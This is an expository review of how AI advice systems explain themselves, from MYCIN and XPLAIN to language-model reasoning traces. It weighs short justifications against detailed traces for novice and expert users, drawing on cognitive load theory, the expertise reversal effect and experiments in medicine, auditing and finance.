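# Explanations for novice and expert users of AI systems: short justifications, detailed reasoning traces and cognitive load

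## What kinds of explanation can an AI system give, and who counts as a novice?

An AI system that gives advice can usually explain it too. The explanation may be a sentence, a page of text or a diagram, and is meant to help a person understand the advice and decide whether to follow it. Designers have had to choose what explanations include since the 1970s, when researchers built the first expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules collected from human specialists. Designers now face the same choice with language models that write out long passages of reasoning before they answer.

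A common design rule is to give novices a short justification in familiar terms and experts the detailed reasoning, preferably at several levels so that they can choose how much to read. The usual argument for this rule is about mental effort. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed 217 studies of advice-giving software and observed that added detail makes an explanation more informative but can take more mental effort to process. They list user expertise as one criterion for choosing the level of detail.

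The rule is harder to test than it looks because justifications aren't always short, and people don't always agree on what an expert is an expert in.

### Four types of explanation

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) reproduces an exchange in which a user asks whether MYCIN treats *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteremia, a bacterial infection of the bloodstream, with carbenicillin. MYCIN answers yes and gives a ranked list of treatments. The first choices combine carbenicillin with one of three aminoglycosides (tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin), and the second choices are the aminoglycosides alone.

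The advice is correct, but the reply doesn't include the reason two drugs are better than one. In serious *Pseudomonas* infections, the two drugs reinforce each other, an effect called synergy. MYCIN's rule omits this because the program can pick the right drugs without it. A specialist in infectious disease can supply the reason from memory, but a medical student may not be able to.

A *reasoning trace* is the sequence of steps that a system records on the way to its answer. MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as choosing a therapy. It finds the rules that bear on that goal and turns each condition in those rules into a new goal, until it reaches facts that it can look up or ask the user for. The trace is the record of this search. A user who types HOW sees the part of the trace below a conclusion, which contains the rules and facts that led to it. A user who types WHY in reply to a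 question from the program sees the part above, which contains the goal that made the question necessary. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) points out that "why" in MYCIN therefore meant only which rule uses this fact and what that rule draws a conclusion about. The trace for the antibiotic advice is brief. The organism is *Pseudomonas*, the infection is bacteremia, and a rule for that combination yields the list.

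A *justification* gives the principle or cause that makes a conclusion or step hold, which in this example is the synergy. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) calls justifications "deep explanations" because they connect a result to a causal model of the subject, and stresses that a system needs extra knowledge to produce them.

A *strategic explanation* describes the overall plan. MYCIN determined what was causing an infection before selecting a treatment, and a strategic explanation of its antibiotic advice would include that ordering. MYCIN could not display this plan because it was implicit in how its authors had arranged the rules. Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, stored the plan separately. In Southwick's example, if a user asked why a recent hospital stay mattered, NEOMYCIN could answer that it was looking into the patient's past medical history to get a fuller picture. *Foundations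 of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes NEOMYCIN's strategic explanations as desirable but possibly onerous because they contain too much detail.

A *terminological explanation* defines the words and concepts that a system uses, such as "bacteremia" or "aminoglycoside". The best early evidence that people need such explanations comes from *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981). In 1979, Swartout taped the questions that medical students and fellows asked while trying out the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program for dosing a heart drug. Some wanted to know how the program calculated a figure, and others wanted a reason for its advice. When the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, one user was unsure whether "stable" included kidneys that worked badly but steadily. Swartout did not formally analyze the tapes, so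 they show that such questions arise but not how often.

### What a trace leaves out

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), makes the difference between a trace and a justification more precise. An argument has a *claim*, which is the statement being argued for, *data*, which are the facts offered to support it, and a *warrant*, which justifies inferring the claim from the data. The warrant may need *backing*, the evidence or authority that supports it. Toulmin also included qualifiers, such as "probably", and rebuttals, which are exceptions that would defeat the claim. Stranieri, Zeleznikow and Yearwood give a legal example in which the claim is that a refugee has a well-founded fear of persecution. The data are that he faces a real chance of persecution and could not reasonably move elsewhere in his own country. The warrant is the legal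 test that connects the data to the claim, and its backing is court rulings.

In the antibiotic case, the claim is that the physician should give carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside. The data are the organism and the site of infection. The warrant is that these drugs work better in combination against this organism. Its backing would be laboratory and clinical results. MYCIN's trace shows the data and the step to the claim, and the justification adds the warrant.

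One could instead treat the program's own rule as the warrant, as Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery did when they fitted Toulmin's scheme to rule-based programs in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*. On that reading, MYCIN does display a warrant, the rule about drugs for *Pseudomonas*, and the synergy becomes backing. But Bench-Capon and colleagues had to drop backing from their scheme because they could find no obvious counterpart for it in a program. On either reading, the trace ends at the rule and does not include the reason for it.

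Bench-Capon and colleagues also distinguish a proof, in which every premise has equal standing, from an argument, which contains whatever is enough to convince a particular listener. Their example is a rule that men over 70 are old, with an exception for Tibetans, whom they suppose to be exceptionally long-lived. The proof that John is old is a complete trace, which lists that he is a man, that his age is 80, that 80 is greater than 70 and that the program cannot show him to be Tibetan. Most people would be content with a much shorter argument, "he is 80". A good argument, unlike a proof, therefore depends on what the listener already accepts.

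### Putting the missing knowledge back

Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program named GUIDON. He had expected the rules to serve as teaching material but found that they lacked the justifications behind them. One rule, in effect, bars tetracycline for children under eight, but it doesn't mention that the drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey called this missing layer *support knowledge*. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, they often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively, because the steps in between are the same for every patient and nobody needs to go through them again.

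A student needs the causal explanation behind a rule, if only to remember the rule. How much explanation the student needs is less clear, because each cause can be explained by a deeper one. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already know, and for most people it is enough to know that tetracycline discolours teeth. He adds that a false explanation can still be useful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it is still a good memory aid.

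Swartout addressed the same problem by having his system, XPLAIN, write the advisory program and record why each part was there. A program can run without the programmer's reasons for each step, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. XPLAIN started from an abstract goal, to administer digitalis, and broke it into smaller goals using two stores of knowledge. One held causal facts about the heart and the drug. The other held principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose if the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's dangerous effects.

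XPLAIN's answers improved on those of the old Digitalis Advisor. When a user typed "why?" in response to a request for the patient's calcium level, the Digitalis Advisor replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's reply to the equivalent question about potassium, quoted in full by Swartout, was that low potassium can contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm, that digitalis adds to this risk, and that the program therefore lowers the dose if potassium is low. XPLAIN's answer is longer and gives a justification, whereas the Digitalis Advisor's answer is part of a trace.

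So a justification can be longer than a trace. The antibiotic example supports the design rule's advice for novices, who need the synergy explained. It gives less support to the advice for experts, since a specialist who already knows about the synergy could work from MYCIN's bare list.

### Traces and explanations from language models

A language model's reasoning trace is the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Like MYCIN's trace, it is a series of steps, but an expert system's trace is a log of the rules that fired, while a language model generates its trace in the same way as its answer. The trace can influence the answer, because the model builds on what it has already written, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer. It may also include material that MYCIN's trace could not. For example, a model that recommends the two antibiotics might mention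 their synergy, the patient's kidneys, the local resistance rates and an idea that it drops halfway. The reader then has to find the justifications and the steps within a single text.

Many products show a *trace summary* instead of the full text. This reduces reading but adds uncertainty. If the summary doesn't mention kidney function, for example, the reader cannot tell whether the model failed to consider it or the summary omitted it.

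A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the answer. If a doctor asks why a model recommended two drugs, for example, the explanation might be that they are synergistic. This is a sound justification of the advice, but it is not evidence that synergy played a part in producing it. Some programs that predate language models had the same problem. They displayed sentences that a programmer had written in advance for each part of the code, and Swartout objected that someone could change the code without changing the sentences, so that the two no longer matched. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to describe even his own rule justifications as post-hoc design rationales, which help a later reader see why somebody wrote a rule but do not prove it correct.

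"Post-hoc" describes where an explanation comes from and "justification" describes its content, so one text can be both. Whether the origin matters depends on the reader's purpose. A post-hoc account works just as well for the student who wants to learn why doctors pair these drugs, but it could be much less useful to an investigator who wants to find out how the system came to recommend the wrong drug.

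### Four ways to be an expert

Early designers mostly treated expertise as one quantity. GUIDON sorted students into four grades from beginner to expert. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, which adjusted its causal detail to the user, took a single expertise rating from 1 to 10, though they suggested that a better version would rate expertise separately for different parts of the subject. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, was sceptical of stereotypes such as "naive" and "expert", arguing that a typical session yields too little information to choose among more than a few crude types, which are a poor guide to what an individual needs.

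"Expertise" can mean at least four different things. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject matter, such as infections and antibiotics. *Machine-learning expertise* is knowledge of how AI systems are built and work. A person can also be *familiar with the particular problem*, like a junior doctor who has looked after a patient all week and remembers an allergy missing from the record. And a person can have *experience with the particular system*, enough to know which of its questions matter and where it tends to go wrong.

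A user can know a subject well and still be new to the program. The users in Swartout's trials had medical training, and the one who was confused by the word "stable" knew what renal function was but lacked experience with the program. The old Digitalis Advisor's traces caused similar trouble because they mixed medical reasoning with bookkeeping, such as adding a thyroid condition to a list of "reasons of reduction". Swartout expected such lines to confuse physicians more than they helped. Southwick argues more generally that even a reader who understands the subject seems to need some knowledge of how the rule base is organised to follow a trace of it. Such traces worked well for the knowledge engineers who built and debugged the systems, but Gilbert considered them of limited value to anyone else.

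If the design rule is that experts should get the detailed reasoning, it has to specify which experts. A consultant physician on her first day with a system is an expert in medicine but a beginner with the system, so a study that recruits "experts" by job title may be measuring how either experts or beginners respond.

### What counts as a better explanation

Studies also differ in what they measure. *Preference* is which explanation people choose when they can compare several, and *satisfaction* is how they rate the one they got. *Understanding* is harder to measure. Researchers may ask people whether they understood, or test whether they can predict what the system will do next, and the results can differ. Nunes and Jannach similarly distinguish transparency from perceived transparency, since users may believe that an explanation reveals how a system works when it does not.

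*Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right. *Overreliance* means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually measure *workload* with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. These ratings record how taxing the task felt, which is only an indirect sign of cognitive load, the demand on working memory. A reader who is thinking hard about an explanation and one who is annoyed by it may also get the same total score.

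A numerical example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and gives a persuasive explanation that makes users more likely to agree with its answers.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Underreliance | 25% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 80% |
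| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 80 |

With the explanation, accuracy rises by eight points, but overreliance doubles. Users do no better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. If the system had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have cut accuracy from about 68% to about 58%. The benefit in the table comes from the quality of the system, and the explanation did not help people tell good answers from bad ones.

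Real studies show similar splits. Nunes and Jannach report one by Ehrlich and colleagues that found no overall effect of explanations, though a closer analysis found that they helped when the system had offered the correct recommendation and not when it hadn't. The review also lists a comparison in which traces beat justifications and strategic explanations on effectiveness and perceived usefulness but made no difference to satisfaction. By contrast, in Ye and Johnson's *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated a system's output, and justifications did the most to change their attitudes towards it. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's argument in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, based on Toulmin's model, that an explanation with adequate justification should be more persuasive and win more trust. A study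 that measures only acceptance cannot show whether that trust is deserved. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend that researchers evaluate how well the person and the machine perform together, as well as how each performs alone.

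## Why would the right explanation depend on what the reader already knows?

Cognitive load theory is the best-developed account of how a text can overload its reader. The educational psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues began developing it in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials work better than others. It is a theory of learning, and its experiments test what students remember and can do afterwards. Applying it to AI advice means assuming that its findings also hold for readers who may only want to make a decision, such as a doctor reading an explanation.

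### Working memory and schemas

The theory starts from two kinds of memory. *Working memory* holds what a person is consciously thinking about. It can handle only a few new items at once, perhaps no more than two or three if they have to be related to each other, and it soon loses them. *Long-term memory* has no practical limit and stores knowledge as *schemas*, organised structures that let a person treat many items as one. IEEE's *Cognitive load* gives the example of a chess position, which can fill a novice's working memory but is retrieved by a master as a single chunk.

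Schemas also guide what a person does next. Kalyuga (2007) explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that someone who lacks the right schema has to search by trial and error, which uses up working memory. Instructions or a worked solution can stand in for the missing schema. Someone who already has the schema doesn't need the instructions and has to spend effort matching them to what they know. People in between do best with guidance on only the unfamiliar parts.

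*Intrinsic load* is the effort of relating the elements a person needs to understand. *Extraneous load* is effort that doesn't serve the person's goal, such as flipping between a diagram and its key. The same sentence can impose either, depending on what the reader knows. A first-year medical student needs a definition of "bacteremia", but it would distract a specialist in infectious disease.

In 1998, Sweller and colleagues added a third category, *germane load*, for extra effort that helps people learn, such as explaining each step of a solution to oneself. Kalyuga concedes that it is sometimes hard to separate from intrinsic load, since both are useful. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019), Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas no longer count it as a separate load. Kalyuga's article for teachers, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, uses only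 the other two categories.

### Counting the elements in a short explanation

XPLAIN's reason for lowering the digitalis dose when potassium is low is a convenient example because it fits into one sentence. A reader who knows the words but no cardiology has to relate five elements to see why the conclusion follows:

1. This patient's potassium is low.
2. Low potassium makes the dangerous rhythm more likely.
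3. Digitalis makes the same rhythm more likely.
4. The two risks add up.
5. A smaller dose of digitalis reduces its share of the risk.

The reader has to consider these elements together. Without the third element, for example, there is no reason to change the dose of digitalis rather than just give the patient potassium. A cardiologist already has elements 2 to 5 in a single schema, roughly "low potassium makes digitalis dangerous", so she only needs to hold that schema and this patient's potassium level in mind.

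If the program displays only the trace "potassium 3.1, threshold 3.5, reduce dose", the cardiologist can still follow it because the potassium level brings the schema to mind. The novice has less to read but can no longer connect the steps. He has to guess the missing links or look them up, which may take more effort than the shorter text saved. A trace with twenty steps, half of them bookkeeping, would be worse for both readers.

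These counts are rough because they depend on a guess about what the reader knows, and someone else might merge elements 3 and 4 or add one for what potassium does in the heart. But on any reasonable count, the novice has to keep more in mind than the cardiologist, and shortening the text does not remove the difference.

### From worked examples to expertise reversal

Much of the evidence for the theory consists of named effects on learning. The *worked-example effect* is that beginners learn more by studying solved problems than by solving similar ones themselves, since they don't have to search for the solution. The *split-attention effect* occurs when a diagram and a text make sense only together but are apart on the page. Readers spend effort matching them up, and learn more if the text is inside the diagram. The *redundancy effect* occurs when the diagram makes sense on its own. The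 text is then just more to process, and readers learn more without it.

Whether a diagram makes sense on its own depends on what the reader already knows. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller therefore predicted that text which helps beginners would become redundant as they learned, and might start to hold them back. This is the *expertise reversal effect*. In 1998 they tested the prediction with novice trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with embedded explanations and others studied the diagrams alone. The researchers tested them at several stages, with intensive training in between. At first the embedded text produced much better results, but its advantage shrank with training, and by the end the trainees who had only the diagrams did better. They also rated their materials as easier to process.

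Kalyuga's review reports the results of this experiment and more than twenty others as effect sizes, which are differences between group averages measured in standard deviations. A positive number in the table below means the version with more support worked better.

| Form of support | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedded in wiring diagrams (operation and troubleshooting test) | +1.67 | −0.44 |
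| Text embedded in wiring diagrams (fault-finding test) | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Definitions placed above difficult words, not in a separate glossary | +0.30 | −0.53 |
| Worked examples instead of free exploration of a database program | +0.91 | −0.31 |
| Worked examples instead of problem solving in geometry | +1.20 | −0.36 |

Most of these experiments were small. The wiring-diagram figures come from 17 trainees at the novice stage and 30 at the later one. If the 30 trainees were divided equally between the two versions, the margin of error on the −0.44 is about ±0.7, so that result could be due to chance, though the −0.88 is less likely to be.

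Another problem is that the novices and experts in many experiments also differ in other ways. The definitions row, for example, compares fifth-graders with university students, who differ in much more than vocabulary. A follow-up with weaker and stronger eighth-graders narrowed the age gap and found a similar pattern (+0.13 and −0.53). *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports a stricter test that randomly chose which students became "experts". All 93 students got an introduction to statistical data analysis, but the "experts" got a version with added examples and illustrations. Half the students then used a computer program with explanations and half used it without. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

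The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combines 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an account for teachers from Learning and the Brain, students with low prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with high prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support would outscore about 69% of beginners with low support, and the average advanced student with low support would outscore about 67% of advanced students with high support.

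The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. These averages cover many kinds of support, so they don't measure the effect of adding a paragraph of explanation to a piece of advice. But they make it unlikely that the reversal is a chance result from a few small experiments.

### Is cognitive load the right explanation?

The reversal could be real even if the theory is wrong about its cause. In 1996 McNamara and colleagues gave students different versions of a science text, some with added explanations of how the ideas connected. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the added explanations. Those who knew more did better without them on questions that required inference or problem solving, although both groups did better with the fuller text on questions about what it stated. McNamara and colleagues attributed the benefit of the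 sparser text to active processing, in which knowledgeable readers work out the missing connections themselves and so understand the subject better (Editing Research, *how less clarity could improve active processing*, 2022).

On this account, a full explanation harms experts by giving them too little to do, whereas on Sweller's account it gives them too much to process. If experts benefit from filling in gaps, a terse explanation from an AI system might not help a doctor who is too rushed to think about it. If they benefit from having less to process, it should help her most when she is rushed.

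Kalyuga replies that in similar experiments, including the one with wiring diagrams, the more knowledgeable learners rated the minimal versions as less demanding. This favours the load account, but only if the ratings are reliable. Researchers usually ask people how easy or difficult a task was, often on a single scale from 1 to 7. Critics doubt that people can report their own mental effort accurately, and point out that nobody knows how the ratings relate to actual load. Defenders consider the ratings valid, and some experiments have other evidence. For example, researchers studying the use of definitions also recorded how long students spent consulting the definitions. The same doubts apply to studies of language-model traces that rely on workload ratings.

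A more basic objection is that cognitive load theory can explain any result. Researchers can call extra effort germane if it improves learning and extraneous if it doesn't. Dropping germane load as a separate category removes part of this problem. Researchers can also count the interacting elements before the experiment, though they still have to decide what counts as an element for a particular reader. The theory's best defence may be that Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller derived the expertise reversal effect from it before testing the effect.

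Motivation is another possible cause. Learning and the Brain suggests that the same support makes beginners feel more competent and advanced students feel less free. Motivation and active processing could both operate alongside cognitive load, and the average effect sizes in the meta-analysis can't separate the three.

### Does the theory support the design rule?

The theory implies that novices need more guidance than experts, which seems at first to contradict the design rule of giving novices a short text and experts a long one.

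A novice's explanation could be shorter than an expert's and still contain more guidance. A novice needs definitions and the connections between ideas spelled out, but only a few at a time. An expert can do without those connections but needs material for checking the answer, such as the data, the steps and the alternatives the system considered.

Good evidence supports the part about novices. Added explanations helped McNamara's less knowledgeable readers, and definitions next to the words helped the fifth-graders. An experiment by Pollock and colleagues (2002), which Kalyuga reviews, supports the advice to limit how many elements interact. Some learners studied the elements in isolation before the full material, while others got the full material from the start. On questions that required relating many elements, novices who started with isolated elements scored 0.86 standard deviations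 higher than novices who didn't. For more knowledgeable learners, the difference was only 0.11.

But the novices in that experiment went on to study the full material, so the experiment supports building up an explanation in stages and gives no reason to stop after the first. As in the potassium example, a one-line justification helps a novice only if it contains the links he lacks. If he lacks many, a good explanation for him may have to be long.

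The evidence for the part about experts is much weaker. Cognitive load theory doesn't predict that experts need more material, and its experiments don't test whether people can detect a wrong answer. One can still argue for this part from the theory's definition of extraneous load as load that doesn't serve the reader's goal. An expert who is trying to learn wastes effort by comparing a familiar explanation with what she already knows, but an expert who is checking the system for mistakes has to make that comparison. Detail that would be redundant in a textbook could therefore help her check the system's answer.

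This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that experts make better decisions when they get more detail. In one experiment on human-machine teaming, explanations made experts perform worse. Kalyuga also notes that redundant material does the most harm when knowledgeable people can't avoid processing it. That favours letting experts open the detail when they want it over always showing a long trace.

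The right explanation also depends on how hard the problem is. Lee and colleagues (2006) used a simulation to teach middle-school students how the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are related. Some students saw only words and numbers, while others also saw icons, such as a burner for temperature. When the material involved two of the quantities at a time, the icons helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more, but when it involved all three, the icons helped both groups. An expert with a hard enough problem may therefore need the same support as a novice.

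The "experts" in these experiments are experts only in a narrow sense. Kalyuga defines expertise as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, and notes that even a preschool child could be an expert at paper folding. The wiring-diagram trainees became experts in this sense after a few weeks of training. The theory would therefore recommend giving a consultant physician who is new to a system a short explanation of the medicine and a fuller one of the system.

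Readers also differ in what they want to be able to do. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *comprehension*, which is knowing that something is the case, from *enabledness*, which is knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song "99 Bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but rearranging the program so that it no longer prints "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness. Someone who only wants to change the starting number doesn't need a longer explanation and may find it annoying, however little they know about programming.

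Clinicians make similar distinctions. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought advice about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. A senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do because they are still learning. This view agrees with the theory, but only two of the clinicians mentioned experience, and they were giving opinions about what colleagues need.

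### Gist, verbatim memory and the wound-care proposal

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, offers a different reason to vary explanations. It proposes that people represent information in forms that range from *verbatim* to *gist*. A verbatim representation is precise, for example "this operation carries a 2% risk of stroke". A gist representation is vaguer and captures what the information means to the person, for example "there is a small chance of something terrible". People can remember the facts correctly and still miss the gist, which is what they need for an informed decision.

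In *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?*, Mombini, Tulu and colleagues (2020) applied this theory to chronic wounds, which clinicians with little specialist training often treat. The team was developing a smartphone app that assesses a photograph of a wound and recommends continuing the treatment, asking a specialist for a non-urgent change, or referring the patient.

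One proposal is that novices and experts would both want rule traces, but in different forms. Novices would prefer a "verbose" trace that sets out all the conditions. For example, a chronic wound needs offloading (taking pressure off it) if it is on the sole of the foot, contains no dead tissue and is not very small. Experts would prefer a "gist" trace with only the main conditions, such as that the wound was recently cleaned of dead tissue and offloaded. This reverses the design rule that novices should get the shorter explanation. It agrees with cognitive load theory to the extent that the longer trace supplies what the novice lacks.

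However, fuzzy-trace theory doesn't clearly lead to this proposal. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* draws on the same theory to argue that users of automated systems need the gist, because precise output alone doesn't tell them what it means. It cites a study of patients deciding whether to take a new medication. They were most willing to take it when charts of its risks and benefits also explained the gist, and this effect was strongest among patients who were poor with numbers. The study measured willingness to take the drug, though, not the quality of the decision.

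Part of the disagreement is about what "gist" means. Mombini and colleagues' gist trace is a shortened list of conditions, which is useful to someone who already knows why they matter. A novice would need a different sort of gist, such as "pressure on the foot is stopping this wound from healing". Neither of the proposed traces contains this kind of justification. The verbose trace lists more conditions but doesn't explain why they call for offloading.

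Mombini and colleagues planned to test their proposal on at least 30 clinicians, including nurses with little or no experience of chronic wounds and nurse practitioners who specialise in them. The clinicians would look at pictures of wounds and make decisions with the help of a verbose trace, a gist trace or extracts from the standard guidelines. It is unclear whether each person would see all three, because the plan describes a within-subject design, in which they would, but also assigns each participant to one of three groups. With separate groups, 30 people would leave about five novices and five experts for each type of explanation, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The paper reports no results, and apparently no test of the proposal has been published since.

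Some physicians would object to giving novices rules at all. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians reviewed several ways to explain an AI system that advises on ventilator settings, and unanimously rejected the rule-based one. They feared that it would make the system look simpler than it was, and that less experienced users would learn unvalidated rules. The researchers therefore didn't show this version to the nurses, so the study didn't test whether it would have misled them.

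The wound-care app would avoid part of this problem by taking its rules from established guidelines. But its recommendations come from a machine-learning model, so the rules would be post-hoc explanations, not a trace of what the model did. A nurse could learn sound wound care from them and still be unable to tell when the model was wrong about a photograph.

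## What did novices and experts ask of the early expert systems?

In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe published a survey of 85 physicians attending a course on medical computing and 61 medical school faculty members who weren't. According to Mueller and colleagues, the physicians strongly wanted consultation programs to explain their advice and to adjust the explanations to each user's background knowledge, but did not insist that the programs be perfectly accurate. The survey recorded what physicians thought they would want, which may differ from what they would read with a patient waiting.

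Few designers acted on the request to tailor explanations to the user or the situation. Nunes and Jannach found only 16 studies that did, and classical expert systems mostly offered some form of trace. Experimenters instead offered people several types of explanation and recorded which ones they opened, or how much they came to agree with the system. Most of these experiments were in accounting and finance.

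### Which explanations changed people's minds?

The auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment evaluated a simulated system and found justifications more convincing than traces or strategic explanations. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, the stakes are high and answers are hard to check. In those fields, it would also be hardest to notice when a persuasive justification supports bad advice.

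A larger experiment with students had a similar result. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, had 260 students use a simulated system to match products to manufacturing processes. Facts helped the students clarify the advice, traces helped them reproduce the reasoning, and justifications led them to accept the conclusion. Justifications also affected ratings with no obvious connection to them, such as how easy the system was to use. If a good reason improves a user's opinion of the whole system, a high score for ease of use doesn't show that the explanation was easy to follow.

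Justifications worked on both practising auditors and students, which counts somewhat against giving justifications to novices and reasoning traces to experts. However, neither experiment was designed to test whether novices need justifications more than experts do.

The rule also recommends short explanations for novices, but the evidence on acceptance favors long ones. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) gave 116 business students graphs of 30 data series. Each graph came with a forecast of the next value, a range that should contain that value 95% of the time, and a justification that was either short or long and either confident or hesitant in tone. The researchers measured how far the students moved the forecasts. Students accepted the ranges more readily when the justification was long and when it was confident.

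Long justifications may have given the students more useful information, but a confident tone also persuaded them, even though it adds no evidence for a forecast. The experiment therefore shows that beginners can find a long explanation convincing, but not whether they understood it better. In an earlier forecasting experiment that Gönül and colleagues describe, a technical account of the method and a plain account of what the forecast meant both made people more willing to accept the advice.

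### Which explanations did people open?

In *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment that most of them had published in 2006. Its results seem at first to support the design rule. The participants were 64 partners and managers and 82 less senior staff, all insolvency professionals. They made a complex judgement with the help of a fully working expert system, so the experiment was more realistic than those with simulated systems.

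While users entered information, the system offered *feedforward* explanations, which described in general terms how the pieces of information related to each other. After making a recommendation, it offered *feedback* explanations, which gave the reasons for that recommendation. Users could also look up definitions.

The junior staff used more feedforward explanations and definitions than the partners and managers, who used more feedback explanations and more explanations of procedure. Arnold and colleagues connect this pattern to the psychologist John Anderson's theory that people acquire skills by first learning *declarative* knowledge, such as definitions and rules, and then turning it into *procedural* knowledge of how to solve problems. The junior staff were still learning the declarative knowledge that their seniors already had.

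The results only partly match the design rule. Junior staff favoured terminological explanations and help with the task, which they wanted before there was an answer to justify, rather than short justifications of the answer. The feedback explanations that senior staff favoured covered both why the system suggested a course of action and what information it had used. Because these explanations combined justification and trace, the experiment doesn't show that experts wanted the trace in particular.

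Two doctoral theses from the University of British Columbia compared novices and experts in financial analysis. Dhaliwal (1993), in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, tested 80 people. Experts and novices opened the same proportion of the available explanations but chose different types. Both groups together used feedback explanations much more than feedforward ones. So although novices in the insolvency experiment liked feedforward explanations more than experts did, that doesn't imply that novices care little about explanations of the result.

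In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, Mao (1995) compared 26 experienced professionals with 29 accounting students and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The system labelled its explanations Why, How and Strategic. The professionals asked for a much higher percentage of How explanations than the students did, and lower percentages of the other two.

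This looks like direct support for the rule, since How was MYCIN's command for displaying the steps behind a conclusion. But the labels had more than one meaning here. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, describe the explanations in FINALYZER, a simulated loan-analysis system that they adapted from Dhaliwal's work and that Mao and Benbasat had also used:

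| Label | When the user asks about a recommendation | When the user asks about a concept, such as a financial ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why the recommendation is relevant and important | Why the concept is useful |
| How | How the system reached the recommendation | The definition of the concept |
| Strategic | How the recommendation relates to other conclusions and to the goal | How the concept relates to other concepts in the task |

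Nah and Benbasat call the explanations in the middle column "reasoning-trace" explanations and those in the right-hand column "deep" explanations. A request for "How" could therefore be a request for a trace or for a definition. Mao's results include both kinds, so the professionals' preference for "How" doesn't show that they wanted more of the reasoning. "Why" explanations cause a similar problem, because Nah and Benbasat class a reason for a recommendation's importance as part of the trace, but other researchers might call it a justification.

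### What made people ask?

The recordings of people thinking aloud give some idea of why they opened explanations. Mao found that people could struggle to understand the system's recommendations when they lacked the relevant knowledge and could not easily reach a deep explanation. Deep explanations helped most when a recommendation involved an unfamiliar concept. Novices and experts also used explanations for different purposes.

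In their 2000 analysis of such recordings, Mao and Benbasat traced many requests to something in the output that struck the user as odd. Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 synthesis of the research had listed three reasons people want an explanation: they notice an anomaly like this, they want to learn, or they need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the task.

Expertise affects all three. A student puzzled by an unfamiliar ratio needs a definition, whereas a loan officer puzzled by a conclusion that contradicts his own needs the grounds for that conclusion, even though both are reacting to an anomaly. On this account, a designer could learn more from what has puzzled the user than from the user's job title.

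Dhaliwal's results suggest a limit to this account. People opened the fewest explanations when they strongly agreed with the system, as one would expect, but also when they strongly disagreed. They opened the most when their agreement was in between. Perhaps someone who is sure that the advice is wrong doesn't think its reasons are worth reading. If so, people may skip explanations when either they or the system has made a serious mistake.

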